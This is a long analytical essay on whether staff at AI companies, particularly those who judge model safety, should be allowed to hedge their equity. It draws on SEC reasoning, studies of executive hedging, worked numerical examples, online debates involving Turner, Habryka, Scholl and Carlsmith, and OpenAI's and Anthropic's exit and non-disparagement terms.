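
The company in the example could have avoided the waste by openly allowing hedging. An employee who knew she could hedge for $2,000 might have accepted $82,000 in shares. The SEC recognised that companies and employees might consider hedging rights when negotiating pay, but could not say how much difference this would make. The company would have saved money, but the employee would still have had no stake in its success.

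Equity can also make employees more cautious than shareholders want. An employee with most of her wealth in one company may avoid risky projects that would be worthwhile for investors who own shares in hundreds of companies. The SEC accepted that hedging could reduce this caution and sometimes make the company more valuable. It concluded that the net effect depends on the employee, the size of the hedge and the instrument.

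The incentive argument also applies to safety. An employee with unhedged shares has a financial reason to prevent a reckless release that would destroy the company, because her shares would lose their value, while a fully hedged colleague has no such reason. However, this incentive only covers harms that the company ends up paying for. If criminals use a model to steal $50 million and the company is never held responsible, the employee's shares may not lose any value.

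It is also unclear how strongly equity motivates one employee among thousands. One commenter disagreed with Turner's concern about his own Google stock because he thought a single person had so little influence on its price that the incentive was "so diffuse" as to be barely worth worrying about. If so, bias is less of a concern, but the incentive argument is weakened just as much, because a hedge hardly reduces a safety researcher's motivation to do her work well if that work hardly affects the value of her shares.

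The SEC singled out "key research scientists" and founding employees as people whose decisions could affect the share price, unlike those of most individual rank-and-file employees. Several investor groups wanted companies to disclose hedging policies for all employees, while business groups and law firms replied that hedging below the executive level did not matter to shareholders. Under the SEC's distinction, the case for a ban is strongest for someone who can stop a major release and weak for a junior tester.

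Even for key staff, the argument is stronger for unvested equity than for vested equity. A company that lets an employee sell all her vested shares has already accepted that she may end her financial interest in them. Her unvested shares, which she cannot sell, are supposed to give her a reason to stay and do good work. If she hedged them, she would still have a reason to stay but much less reason to care about the share price.

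### Research on managers who hedge

If hedging weakens incentives, managers who hedge should run their companies differently. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy looked for this in a 2015 study of corporate insiders' derivative trades between 1996 and 2006. According to the SEC's summary, they found no evidence that hedging was associated with significant changes in how companies managed their reported earnings, how much they invested, including in research and development, or how much risk they took.

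This is the best available evidence against the incentive argument, but it is not decisive. A manager who hedges a small part of her holdings still has most of them at risk, and the companies that allowed hedging may have been those where it did least harm. The study found mixed evidence on whether the hedges solved a problem with managers' incentives or were a sign of badly designed pay. The SEC also doubted whether data that ended in 2006 still reflected current practice.

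They also found that insiders were more likely to use derivatives when their company's shares were overvalued, which gives some support to the insider trading argument. Those insiders may have known something that investors did not, or they may have thought the price was too high from public information alone. Hedging was also more common where insiders owned more of the company and where the chief executive's pay depended more on its performance, as one would expect if managers were also trying to reduce their own risk.

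An earlier study by Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001) searched the trading reports that insiders filed from January 1996 to December 1998 for zero-cost collars, in which the money from selling a call option pays for a put option. It found only 87. The companies had median assets of $401 million, compared with $3.84 billion for the S&P 500 at the time. The SEC took this as a sign that insiders at smaller companies used collars more often, but the 2015 study found some evidence that derivative use was more likely at larger companies.

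Companies can also respond to hedging without banning it. Huasheng Gao's *Optimal Compensation Contracts When Managers Can Hedge* (2010) models this response and predicts that a company will tie its chief executive's pay more strongly to the share price if he can hedge cheaply, to make up for what he is likely to offset. Gao found support for this in data on chief executives. An AI company could similarly give staff more equity because they can hedge it, but this could become expensive.

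These studies cover executives, so they don't show what would happen if safety staff could hedge. Researchers can study executives because executives have to report their trades publicly, which ordinary employees don't. Executives also control budgets and earnings reports, whereas a safety researcher mostly affects the company through what she finds and whether she reports it, neither of which the studies measured.

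There is some evidence that equity affects ordinary employees as a group, which is a weaker claim than that hedging would change their behaviour. The SEC cites three studies:

- Kim and Ouimet (2014) found that small employee share plans raised productivity at companies of moderate size. The effect was weaker when there were many employees, since each could benefit from the others' effort without adding much herself.
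- Chang and colleagues (2015) found that options for non-executive staff increased innovation, mainly by encouraging them to take risks.
- Bova and colleagues (2015) found that employees' options increased corporate risk-taking, while their shares reduced it.

A hedging ban therefore probably protects a real incentive, but that incentive doesn't always make people cautious. Someone whose options have an exercise price near the current share price has a lot to gain from a risky success and little more to lose from a failure. These studies are also about business risk, not the risk that a model will harm the public.

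### Profiting when the employer does badly

The incentive argument is that an employee who hedges her shares may stop caring whether the price falls, and if her hedge is too large, she would benefit from a fall. Suppose she owns 1,000 shares at $83 and pays $5 each for puts on 3,000 shares with the same strike. If the price drops to $66.40, she loses $16,600 on her shares and receives $49,800 from the puts. After the $15,000 she paid for the puts, she is $18,200 better off.

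An employee in this position has a reason to exaggerate a danger, leak an embarrassing test result, or neglect a problem she should fix. Safety staff have unusually good opportunities to do these things, because they know where the models are weak and may be the first to hear about an incident. Few would, but a company can't easily tell which ones.

Allowing hedging would hurt honest employees too. If a researcher warned that a model was dangerous and a journalist found that she stood to gain $18,200 from a fall in the share price, people would reasonably wonder about her motives. The company could use her trades to dismiss the warning even if it was true. If staff were free to make such trades, people might suspect even a researcher who had made none.

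This argument does not justify banning every hedge. An employee who hedges exactly the shares she owns gains nothing from a fall, so a company could set the same limit that the law sets for officers. But a hedge of the right size can later become too large. If she buys one-year puts on 1,000 shares and sells those shares at the next opportunity, the puts become a pure bet on a fall. The same happens if she hedges unvested shares and resigns before they vest. A limit would work only if the company kept checking her hedges against her holdings, while under a complete ban it would not have to calculate the right size for anyone.

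### Warnings that cost money to give

Someone replying to Adam Scholl, who has argued for letting AI company staff hedge, went beyond the point that hedging damages credibility and argued that a warning is more persuasive when the person who gives it loses money as a result. Economists call this a costly signal. An employee who will lose $166,000 if investors believe her is unlikely to raise an alarm for fun or to settle a score, so if she does raise one, that is evidence that she means it. The evidence would be weaker if she had hedged, because she would lose less money.

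This helps only if she gives the warning, and the cost that makes it believable may also stop her from giving it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A company's board initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The second and third columns show how often an employee would give a warning if the model were dangerous and if it were safe, and the last shows what the board should believe after hearing one.

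| Cost of warning to the employee | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Board's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Moderate | 40% | 2% | 69% |
| Very large | 5% | 0.1% | 85% |

The estimates follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In the first row, 8% of all cases involve a dangerous model and a warning (80% of 10%), and 18% involve a safe model and a false alarm (20% of 90%). The model is therefore dangerous in 8 of every 26 cases with a warning, or 31%.

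Suppose the board stops a release only when it thinks the model is more likely dangerous than not. It would ignore warnings that cost the employee little. A moderate cost would work best, and the board would stop 40% of dangerous models. If the board instead stops a release once it puts the chance of danger at 25%, low-cost warnings work better. It would stop 80% of dangerous models but also hold up 20% of safe ones. Making warnings very costly works poorly in both cases because the employee would speak up about only one dangerous model in 20, though the board would almost always believe her.

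The costly-signal argument is therefore strongest when the listener is sceptical and has no other way to judge the warning. That should be unusual inside an AI company, where a tester can hand over her logs and a colleague can repeat the test. How much money she stands to lose should then hardly matter. It matters more when a former employee speaks to the public about something she cannot prove without revealing confidential material.

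The public would also need to know that she had something to lose. Outsiders rarely know how many shares an employee owns, or whether she has already sold them. A company-wide hedging ban gives outsiders some assurance that she has not secretly protected herself. An employee who was free to hedge could provide the same assurance by not hedging and showing her brokerage records, but only if people believed the records were complete.

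An employee who hedges could still lose a lot of money by giving a warning. If the employee with 20,000 shares loses her job after a public warning and the share price falls by 20%, a hedge on her vested shares saves her only a fifth of the total loss. She would still bear the other four-fifths, which is some evidence that she is sincere.

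## The case that unhedged equity biases safety decisions

Alex Turner wanted to hedge his Google stock because he thought it might affect his judgement at Google DeepMind. In *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?*, a dialogue with Oliver Habryka online by late October 2023, he said he wanted to "make clearheaded decisions about deployment and research directions" without thinking that a choice that was risky for society might make him richer.

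Turner was due to receive the stock over about four years. Habryka expected its price to depend a good deal on how much Google invested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A safety researcher who persuaded Google to slow down could therefore reduce the value of their own pay.

Turner aimed for a net position near zero in Google stock, which is effectively a full hedge. His job and salary would still depend on Google. Habryka thought the hedge could realistically leave Turner about as exposed to Google's fortunes as an employee who received no stock.

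### The options Turner considered

The table lists the main options that the two men, who post as habryka and TurnTrout, discussed, with the difficulty each one met.

| Option | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decline the stock | It was a larger part of the pay than Turner had realised, and many companies dislike such requests |
| Sell the shares forward, with dates matched to vesting | If he left early, he would still owe shares he had never received |
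| Short as many shares as he would receive in four years | If the price rose a lot, he might not have the money to buy them back |
| Use collars, adding new ones over time | Later collars would lock in the price at that time, which might be lower |
| Ask for grants fixed in dollars | Google would have to agree |
| Sell the stock to a fund for safety researchers | Nobody had set one up |

Most of these difficulties arose because Turner did not know how long he would stay or how much extra stock he might earn. Habryka suggested a custom contract in which a buyer would take the new shares at each vesting date, at a price agreed at the start. The contract would end if Turner left Google. Suppose 1,000 shares vest each quarter and the agreed price is $100. Turner receives $100,000 a quarter whether the shares are worth $80 or $130. If he resigns after a year, he owes nothing, whereas someone who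 had sold four years of stock forward would still owe the remaining three years.

The buyer takes on the risk and has to keep enough money available to pay for every batch. Habryka thought it would be very hard to find a buyer who would charge less than 2% of the stock's value ($20,000 on $1 million of stock), but quite likely that someone would do it for 10% ($100,000). He guessed that people would pay about 5% ($50,000). Turner was willing to pay 2%, but he didn't want to spend time each month on calculations that he could trust only a few people to do for him. Habryka wondered whether to start a fund himself, since more than half of its money would be free again after two years.

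Turner said that the hedging ban in his contract "probably kills most workarounds". It would cover the short sale and the collars, and almost certainly the forward sale and the fund. Declining the stock and fixing grants in dollars are not hedges, but both need Google's consent. The ban left Turner with few ways to remove the conflict without his employer's help.

Readers of the dialogue proposed ways around the ban. One suggested that Turner promise a friend, in a private note, to sell him Google shares at a set price in the next trading window. Another replied that this was still a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The simplest advice in the comments was to sell each batch of shares as soon as it vested, but Turner would still bear the price risk on his unvested shares. If he were granted 10,000 shares vesting evenly over four years, 5,000 would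 be at risk after two years.

One reader suggested betting against technology shares in general. This works when Google moves with the rest of the sector, but the reader noted that it would fail if Turner had to decide whether to press a button that halved Google's value. Suppose he holds $500,000 of Google stock and shorts $500,000 of a technology fund, and Google makes up 10% of the fund. If Google's shares halve and nothing else changes, he loses $250,000 on the stock and gains only $25,000 on the fund. The hedge is weakest for the safety decisions he was worried about, which are those that hurt Google alone.

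### Whether one employee can affect the share price

The commenter who called the incentive "so diffuse" argued that Google's share price mostly depends on its advertising business and the wider economy, and that another person in Turner's job would probably have made similar decisions. Turner was not very worried that the stock would change his behaviour. He thought the risk depended on how much his decisions affected the price and how much he helped decide on releases.

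An executive working on safety at Google replied to the dialogue that they "basically" never thought about the share price in normal work, except in public communication. There they were very careful, because a bad remark could cause a public relations disaster, but no talk could be good enough to raise the price. This rare first-hand account suggests that the share price affects what senior safety staff say in public. It doesn't show that the executive was protecting personal wealth, since a loyal employee with no shares might be just as careful.

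Habryka answered that safety researchers' influence was likely to grow. Governments would consult them about rules that affected Google, and a senior researcher already had a decent chance of testifying to Congress. He wanted such a person to feel free to say that Google's AGI programme should be shut down, or that Google should be liable for harm caused by its AI, even though either statement could lower the share price.

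He also cited OpenAI, whose employees seemed unable or unwilling to criticise it because of their equity. That example is mainly about forfeiture risk, which a hedge on the share price does not cover. The Hindu's *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports that Altman, the chief executive, admitted in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit terms had included a provision for cancelling departing employees' equity, but said the company had never used it.

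The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of decisions. The employee with 20,000 shares worth $1.66 million would lose $166 if an ordinary decision of hers lowered the share price by 0.01%, and she would hardly notice. If she had to decide whether to stop a project, and stopping it would halve the share price, it would cost her $830,000. She may face a decision like that only once, or never, so an employee who says she never thinks about the share price can be right about nearly every day she has worked.

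The Google executive doubted that such a moment would come in this form. The executive thought that nobody could stop a major project alone, and that a crisis that serious would hurt the whole market, not only Google. Sharing a decision does reduce each person's effect on the stock price. But if every member of a committee holds the stock, the committee still has a conflict of interest, and each member would bear the full loss on her own shares if it voted to stop.

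Turner thought he could wait and buy a more expensive hedge if he ever became important enough to need one. Habryka replied that people might be more willing to put him in charge of such a decision if he had already given up his stake. But another commenter expected Google to prefer giving power to people with a financial stake in its share price. If so, the employees with the most influence over safety would also tend to have the strongest financial reason to avoid a stop.

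In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to stop Google from signing a military contract that lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers resigned, but might listen if 10 hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose such a deal. Google signed one anyway, and Turner left.

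Turner's estimate supports the diffuse-incentive objection for most employees and weakens it for a few. It doesn't show that stock kept his colleagues from acting. He also failed to get the public statements he wanted from prominent academics outside Google, so Google's equity pay cannot explain all the reluctance he met.

### Equity for the people who assess the risks

Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, observes that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Almost everyone whose job is to raise the alarm therefore risks a large personal loss by doing so. Scholl proposes paying them in cash, which would leave them with nothing to hedge.

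A commenter on Scholl's proposal estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. That is roughly $530,000 to $600,000 of equity each year, so a 20% fall in the share price would reduce the value of a single year's grant by $107,000 to $120,000. This equity estimate is lower than OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million in stock per employee.

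Scholl's second step is more open to question. A permanent halt would almost certainly lower an AI company's share price, but a two-week delay might not, and investors might even welcome a delay that prevented an expensive accident. So the conflict of interest is much larger for someone who might recommend abandoning a line of models than for a tester whose findings lead to a small fix before release.

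It is also unclear who counts as a risk evaluator. Someone answering a reader's question gave company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) as the most obvious examples. Even they appeared to receive equity, the person added, judging by job advertisements at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Another reader wanted nobody in a technical or policy job to have a claim on profits, so that more people could look at the risks without that distortion. This wider group would include the engineers who tell evaluators what a model can do and how soon a problem could be fixed.

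Elsewhere, Scholl has raised the same conflict with someone who was influencing AI policy while married to the president of a major AI company. He guessed that this person might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. His argument therefore also applies to people who don't work at an AI company but whose household wealth depends on one.

In late 2025, Joe Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk, to help Anthropic design the document that sets out the character and values of its Claude models. Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity when his own assessment might suggest that further training or release was unsafe.

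Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and distinguished two forms of it. Equity could bias his judgement about what was safe, and it could give him a reason to do what was best for a shareholder even if he could see that it was worse for the world. He thought the conflict affected leaders most, because they had more equity and more influence. Refusing the equity would greatly reduce the conflict and let outsiders see that he did not have that particular bias, but a wish to protect his salary could still bias him.

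He planned to accept the equity anyway because he did not want to turn down such a large amount casually. He mentioned what he could donate, along with his family, his security and his freedom to fund his own projects. He intended to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its equity lose value, and to give up the equity later if the conflict came to seem too serious.

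Carlsmith's other views show how large the conflict could become. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at more than 10%, and he thought Anthropic might at some point need to drop out of the race to build advanced AI. He wished he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure. If he ever had to argue for dropping out, he would probably be arguing for one of the worst decisions for Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic was still private when he wrote, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a $1 trillion public company.

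A weakness of his plan to reconsider later is that, if equity can bias his judgement, it can also bias his judgement about whether the equity has become a problem. Changing his decision would also cost him more as his shares vested and if their price rose.

### A conscious calculation of the loss

Equity could affect a safety decision in at least three ways: an employee could knowingly weigh her own financial loss, she could judge the evidence more favourably without noticing, or colleagues with the same financial interest could pressure her. Hedging her own shares would help with some of these much more than others.

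The conscious calculation is the easiest to describe with numbers. Suppose an evaluator would pay $900,000 to avoid approving a dangerous model and $100,000 to avoid delaying a safe one. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. If money does not affect her, she recommends a delay when the expected cost of releasing is higher than the expected cost of delaying:

p × $900,000 > (1 − p) × $100,000

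The two sides are equal at p = 10%, so she recommends a delay whenever she thinks the danger is more likely than that. Suppose she owns the 20,000 shares and expects a delay to lower their price by 5%. This adds $83,000 to the cost of delaying and raises her threshold to 18.3%. She would now approve a model she thinks has a 15% chance of being dangerous, although she would have delayed it without the shares.

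If she hedges her vested half, the delay costs her only $41,500 and the threshold falls to about 14%. Hedging the unvested half too would bring it back to 10%, provided she keeps her job. A personal hedge therefore works well against this bias, to the extent that it covers her shares.

The calculation leaves out what would happen to her shares if the model really was dangerous. If she expects a dangerous release to halve the share price, it would cost her another $830,000, and the condition for recommending a delay becomes:

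p × $1,730,000 > (1 − p) × $100,000 + $83,000

The threshold is then 10% again. With these numbers, her unhedged equity causes no bias, because the possible loss from an accident balances the loss from the delay. The bias returns if the harm falls on people outside the company, or if it happens after she has sold. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) notes that a researcher whose equity vests in three years may feel little financial concern about a danger that would only appear much later.

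Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, is a public example of someone who knew about his financial interest and spoke anyway. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he kept his OpenAI stock. When the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked him in November why he had not given it up, he replied "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

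Coxon accepted that the shares made his case harder to argue. A full hedge would have let him say that he no longer gained or lost from OpenAI's share price, though he would still have kept the value of his shares. His example shows that equity does not silence everyone, but it can't show how many others made the same calculation and stayed quiet, because they would have had no reason to announce it.

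### Bias in judging the evidence

An evaluator can also be biased without deciding to put money first. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, a person who wants a certain answer looks harder for faults in the evidence against it. An evaluator who would lose money from a delay might do this and still believe she had applied the same standard to every result.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the evaluator accepts every pass, but after a failure suspects a fault in the set-up and runs the test once more, the chance that the model passes at least once rises to 51% (1 − 0.7²). With a third attempt, it is about 66%. The evaluator has not lied about any result and may have had a plausible reason for each new test.

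This differs from the conscious calculation, in which the evaluator estimates the danger correctly but requires more of it before she acts. Here her standard stays at 10%, but she might estimate the danger at 8% when the evidence supports 15%. Both lead her to approve the same model. A supervisor could detect the first problem by asking for her estimate and letting someone else decide, but that would not help with the second.

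This kind of error can easily affect judgements about AI risk. In the discussion of Carlsmith's decision, one participant doubted that a person whom equity could sway was right for such a job. Another replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious that human survival is at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear.

An Anthropic employee who held equity disagreed that it biased him much. He said he did not notice it affecting him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and that he might never have thought about it. When someone objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, he accepted this as a risk but still believed that the value of his equity accounted for a tiny part of his bias.

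His testimony is useful evidence against a conscious calculation, at least for him, but much weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, which by definition he would not notice. The objection is also limited, because it would apply equally well if equity had no effect on him. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how evaluators with and without equity judge the same evidence. Nobody in these discussions cited such a comparison at an AI company.

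A personal hedge could reduce this bias if the bias comes from wanting the share price to stay high. The employee would need to hedge before seeing the results, because a later hedge would not change how she had already read them and might be insider trading. Turner wanted to arrange his hedge before he started work, which would have avoided both problems. A hedge cannot remove other reasons to want a reassuring answer, such as having helped to build the model.

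A commenter suggested that Turner could hand his finances to someone else so that he wouldn't know whether he owned Google stock. The reply was that everyone at Google receives unvested stock they cannot sell, so Turner would find it hard to believe he had none.

### Pressure from colleagues with the same stake

An evaluator's hedge covers only her own equity. In June 2026, a 5% fall in Anthropic's share price would have cost holders of its employee options a total of about $5 billion. If the evaluator in the earlier example had hedged all her shares, she would have avoided an $83,000 loss, but her managers and colleagues would still have had a strong financial interest in her answer.

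*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops this idea. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies gradually give up their social commitments. Suppose a buyer offers to pay more for a company because he plans to run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. A shareholder with one vote in a million knows her refusal would change nothing, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who expect this may make the company dirtier themselves to keep control.

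OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent such drift by limiting investors' power over their boards. The article argues that they guarded against the wrong people. By giving equity to employees and important suppliers, they created what it calls "superstakeholders", who want profits as much as investors do and can do more damage by leaving. A company can survive if an investor sells his shares, but perhaps not if most of its researchers resign together.

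The article's main example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board fired Altman, employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, and within days he was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had fired him soon left. The employees had money at risk, because outside investors were backing out of buying staff shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman's return, a sale of employee shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital went ahead in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

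This fits the theory, but the article says it "can only speculate" about what happened. Employees may have trusted Altman or thought the board had acted unfairly. Even without shares, they would have had reason to protect their jobs and projects. The crisis shows that staff acting together can defeat a board whose legal duty is to a mission, but it doesn't show how much equity motivated them.

The article also claims that employees with equity, because they share in the gains, want riskier and more profitable choices than employees on salary alone do. The study by Bova and colleagues supports this for options but not for shares.

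Colleagues who hold equity can put pressure on a safety evaluator without threatening her. Managers may ask for more evidence to delay a release than to approve it, and engineers may be slow to volunteer bad news. If motivated reasoning biases most of them in the same direction, discussing the evidence together will not correct the error, and an evaluator who disagrees may start to doubt herself. Hedging her own equity might make her more willing to disagree, but she would still need the others to act on her findings.

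Giving evaluators a different financial position could make this harder. One commenter on Scholl's proposal, who still favoured cash pay, described the argument that colleagues are more likely to respect a costly decision from someone they see as one of their own. Colleagues might think an evaluator who is known to have hedged is less loyal, and might dismiss her warning for that reason.

If every employee could hedge, their shared interest in a high share price would shrink. That would be a much larger change than Turner wanted for himself. Outside investors would have to take on billions of dollars of risk. The value of employees' unhedged, unvested equity and future grants would still depend on the share price.

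Even an employee with no selfish interest in the share price could be influenced by his colleagues' equity. The Anthropic employee who doubted that his own shares influenced him had made a binding promise to give half of them to charity. He pointed out that many colleagues planned to donate to similar causes and together held far more equity than he did. He estimated that without his own shares he would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially, so hedging them all would have left that reason almost unchanged.

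## The case that other ties bind staff more tightly

An employee who publicly calls her company's model dangerous may lose her job and her unvested equity, and she may have signed a contract that forbids her to criticise the company at all. A hedge on her shares would protect her against a fall in the share price, but not against either of these risks. This is the main reason to think hedging bans are a minor matter. The best-known disputes between AI companies and their staff have also been about dismissals and gag clauses, and hedging has hardly come up.

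### How much of the cost a hedge removes

A short formula separates price risk from the rest. Let V be the value of an employee's vested equity and U the value of her unvested equity. Her warning lowers the share price by a fraction d, and q is the chance that she loses her job because of it. She has hedged a fraction h of her vested equity. Compared with keeping quiet, her expected cost of speaking is:

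d(1 − h)V + (1 − q)dU + qU

The first term is her loss on vested shares that she has not hedged. The second is the fall in the value of her unvested shares, which affects her only if she keeps the job. If she loses the job, she forfeits those shares, and qU is her expected loss from forfeiting them. It uses the share price before the warning because the shares would have been worth that much if she had said nothing.

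The table applies the formula to the employee with 20,000 shares at $83, half of them vested, and to a senior colleague with ten times as much vested equity. Both cases are illustrative, and the values of d and q are invented.

| Illustration | Loss on vested shares | Expected price loss on unvested shares | Expected forfeiture | Total cost | Part a full hedge of V removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
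| Public warning, d = 20%, q = 50% | $166,000 | $83,000 | $415,000 | $664,000 | 25% |
| Public warning, d = 2%, q = 50% | $16,600 | $8,300 | $415,000 | $439,900 | 4% |
| Senior colleague, d = 20%, q = 50% | $1,660,000 | $83,000 | $415,000 | $2,158,000 | 77% |
| Internal memo, d = 2%, q = 0 | $16,600 | $16,600 | $0 | $33,200 | 50% |

In the first row, a full hedge saves the employee $166,000, the same amount she would save if her chance of dismissal fell from 50% to 25%. In the second row, where her warning lowers the share price by only 2%, reducing the chance of dismissal by about two percentage points is worth as much as the hedge. Most warnings from junior staff probably have little effect on the share price, so the second row is likely closer to their position.

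A hedge on her vested shares can also remove at most V/(V + U) of the cost, where V is the value of her vested shares and U the value of her unvested ones. This is because the unvested shares lose at least as large a fraction of their value as the vested ones, since she either keeps them at the lower price or loses them completely. If she has a single grant that vests evenly over four years and has sold nothing, the hedge can remove at most 25% of the cost after one year and 75% after three. Google staff can sell vested shares in the next trading window, so V may be close to zero there, and a hedge would then remove almost none of the cost.

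The senior colleague has much more to gain from a hedge. A guarantee that the company would never dismiss him would save him $332,000, while a full hedge would save him $1.66 million. Hedging bans therefore matter little to most junior staff and a good deal to senior staff, who also have more say over whether a model is released. The junior employee may still be more frightened, even though he could lose over three times as much, because her expected cost is 40% of her equity and his is 24%.

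The internal memo is an exception. Nobody dismisses the employee for writing it, so only the price risk remains, and the hedge removes half of it. The other ties strongly discourage public criticism but have much less effect on the everyday judgements that worried Turner.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used equity that people had already earned to stop them from criticising it after they left. OpenAI (2024) set out the terms in a letter to staff who had resigned and in a General Release. Vested equity normally belongs to employees whatever they do next, but anyone leaving OpenAI with vested units (the profit participation units that it then granted) had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. This condition came from the agreements under which OpenAI had granted the units, so employees had accepted it long before they thought about leaving.

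The release itself allowed much less time. It became void if she did not sign within seven days, after which she would presumably have needed OpenAI to offer her another one before the 60 days ran out. She had a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to accept these terms:

- She could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for statements that were true.
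- She had to keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- If OpenAI established that she had broken these promises, it could take back her units and recover its legal costs.
- Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco instead of an open court.

The release barred her from telling a journalist or a former colleague that she thought the company was reckless. It allowed her to give information to government agencies, although whistleblowers later complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules.

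The secrecy clause also misled outsiders. When a former safety researcher said nothing about OpenAI, people outside the company could not tell whether she had no complaint or had signed the agreement. Until 2024, most of them did not know the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", but he had no particular disclosure in mind and was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the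 confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

A 2% fall in the value of his $1.7 million of equity would have cost him $34,000. He risked the whole amount, 50 times as much, by refusing to sign, and hedging against a fall in price would not have reduced that risk.

On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper published the exit terms in Vox. Her summary, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, described a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her article. The next day, Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity for refusing to sign, and said he had not known about the provision. According to AIWI, Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provisions and approved them.

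OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to an estimate in a LessWrong post that Scholl co-wrote. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though most of the others may have had no reason to announce it.

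OpenAI could put pressure on people who owned units without cancelling them, because former staff could sell their units only through tender offers and the company controlled who took part. Critics pointed out in 2024 that anyone shut out of every tender would own units worth millions on paper and have no way to sell them. OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity did not mention tenders. Former employees sold shares in the October 2025 tender, but it is unclear from accounts of that sale whether they included anyone who had refused to sign.

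The exit terms did not silence everyone. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control much more capable future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It is unclear whether he had signed a release when he wrote this. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. The large number of signatures is also weak evidence that the terms suppressed warnings, because people with nothing critical to say gave up little by signing.

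### What cancellation does to someone with a hedge

A hedge might have left Kokotajlo worse off. If an employee had sold $1.7 million of vested units forward at their current value and OpenAI had then cancelled the units, the forward contract would still have applied. The same happens when an employee forfeits unvested shares that she has hedged.

| Value of the cancelled units at settlement | Without the hedge | With the hedge |
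|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | $0 | gains $850,000 |
| $1.7 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5.1 million | $0 | owes $3.4 million |

OpenAI's valuation rose from $80 billion in February 2024 to $852 billion in 2026. The value of each unit rose by less, because part of the increase was new investors' money, but a forward sale in early 2024 would very probably have left the seller with a large debt.

She would not have owed this debt with a put, so hedging does not always make cancellation worse. Forwards and collars can make it worse because she gives up gains under them.

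Exclusion from tender offers would have caused a milder version of the same problem. If the units tripled in value, she would still own $5.1 million of them, but she could not sell any to pay the $3.4 million. A company that can cancel equity or block its sale therefore has more power over an employee who has sold her shares forward than over one with no hedge. Permission to hedge would have helped OpenAI's departing staff little unless the company also promised not to cancel their vested units or block their sale.

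### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also asked some staff not to criticise it, through non-disparagement terms that it included by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that employees had never risked losing vested equity by criticising the company. He said that the routine use of these terms conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June.

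Anyone who had signed was now free to say so. According to AIWI, Anthropic also said it would not enforce existing terms against employees who raised safety concerns.

Severance is an extra payment a company offers a departing employee. An employee who refuses $50,000 of severance in order to speak freely gives up money she never had, and she keeps her shares. Kokotajlo expected to lose pay he had already earned over two years of work. In both cases, speaking freely means giving up money, but Kokotajlo stood to lose far more, and living on his savings would not have prevented the loss.

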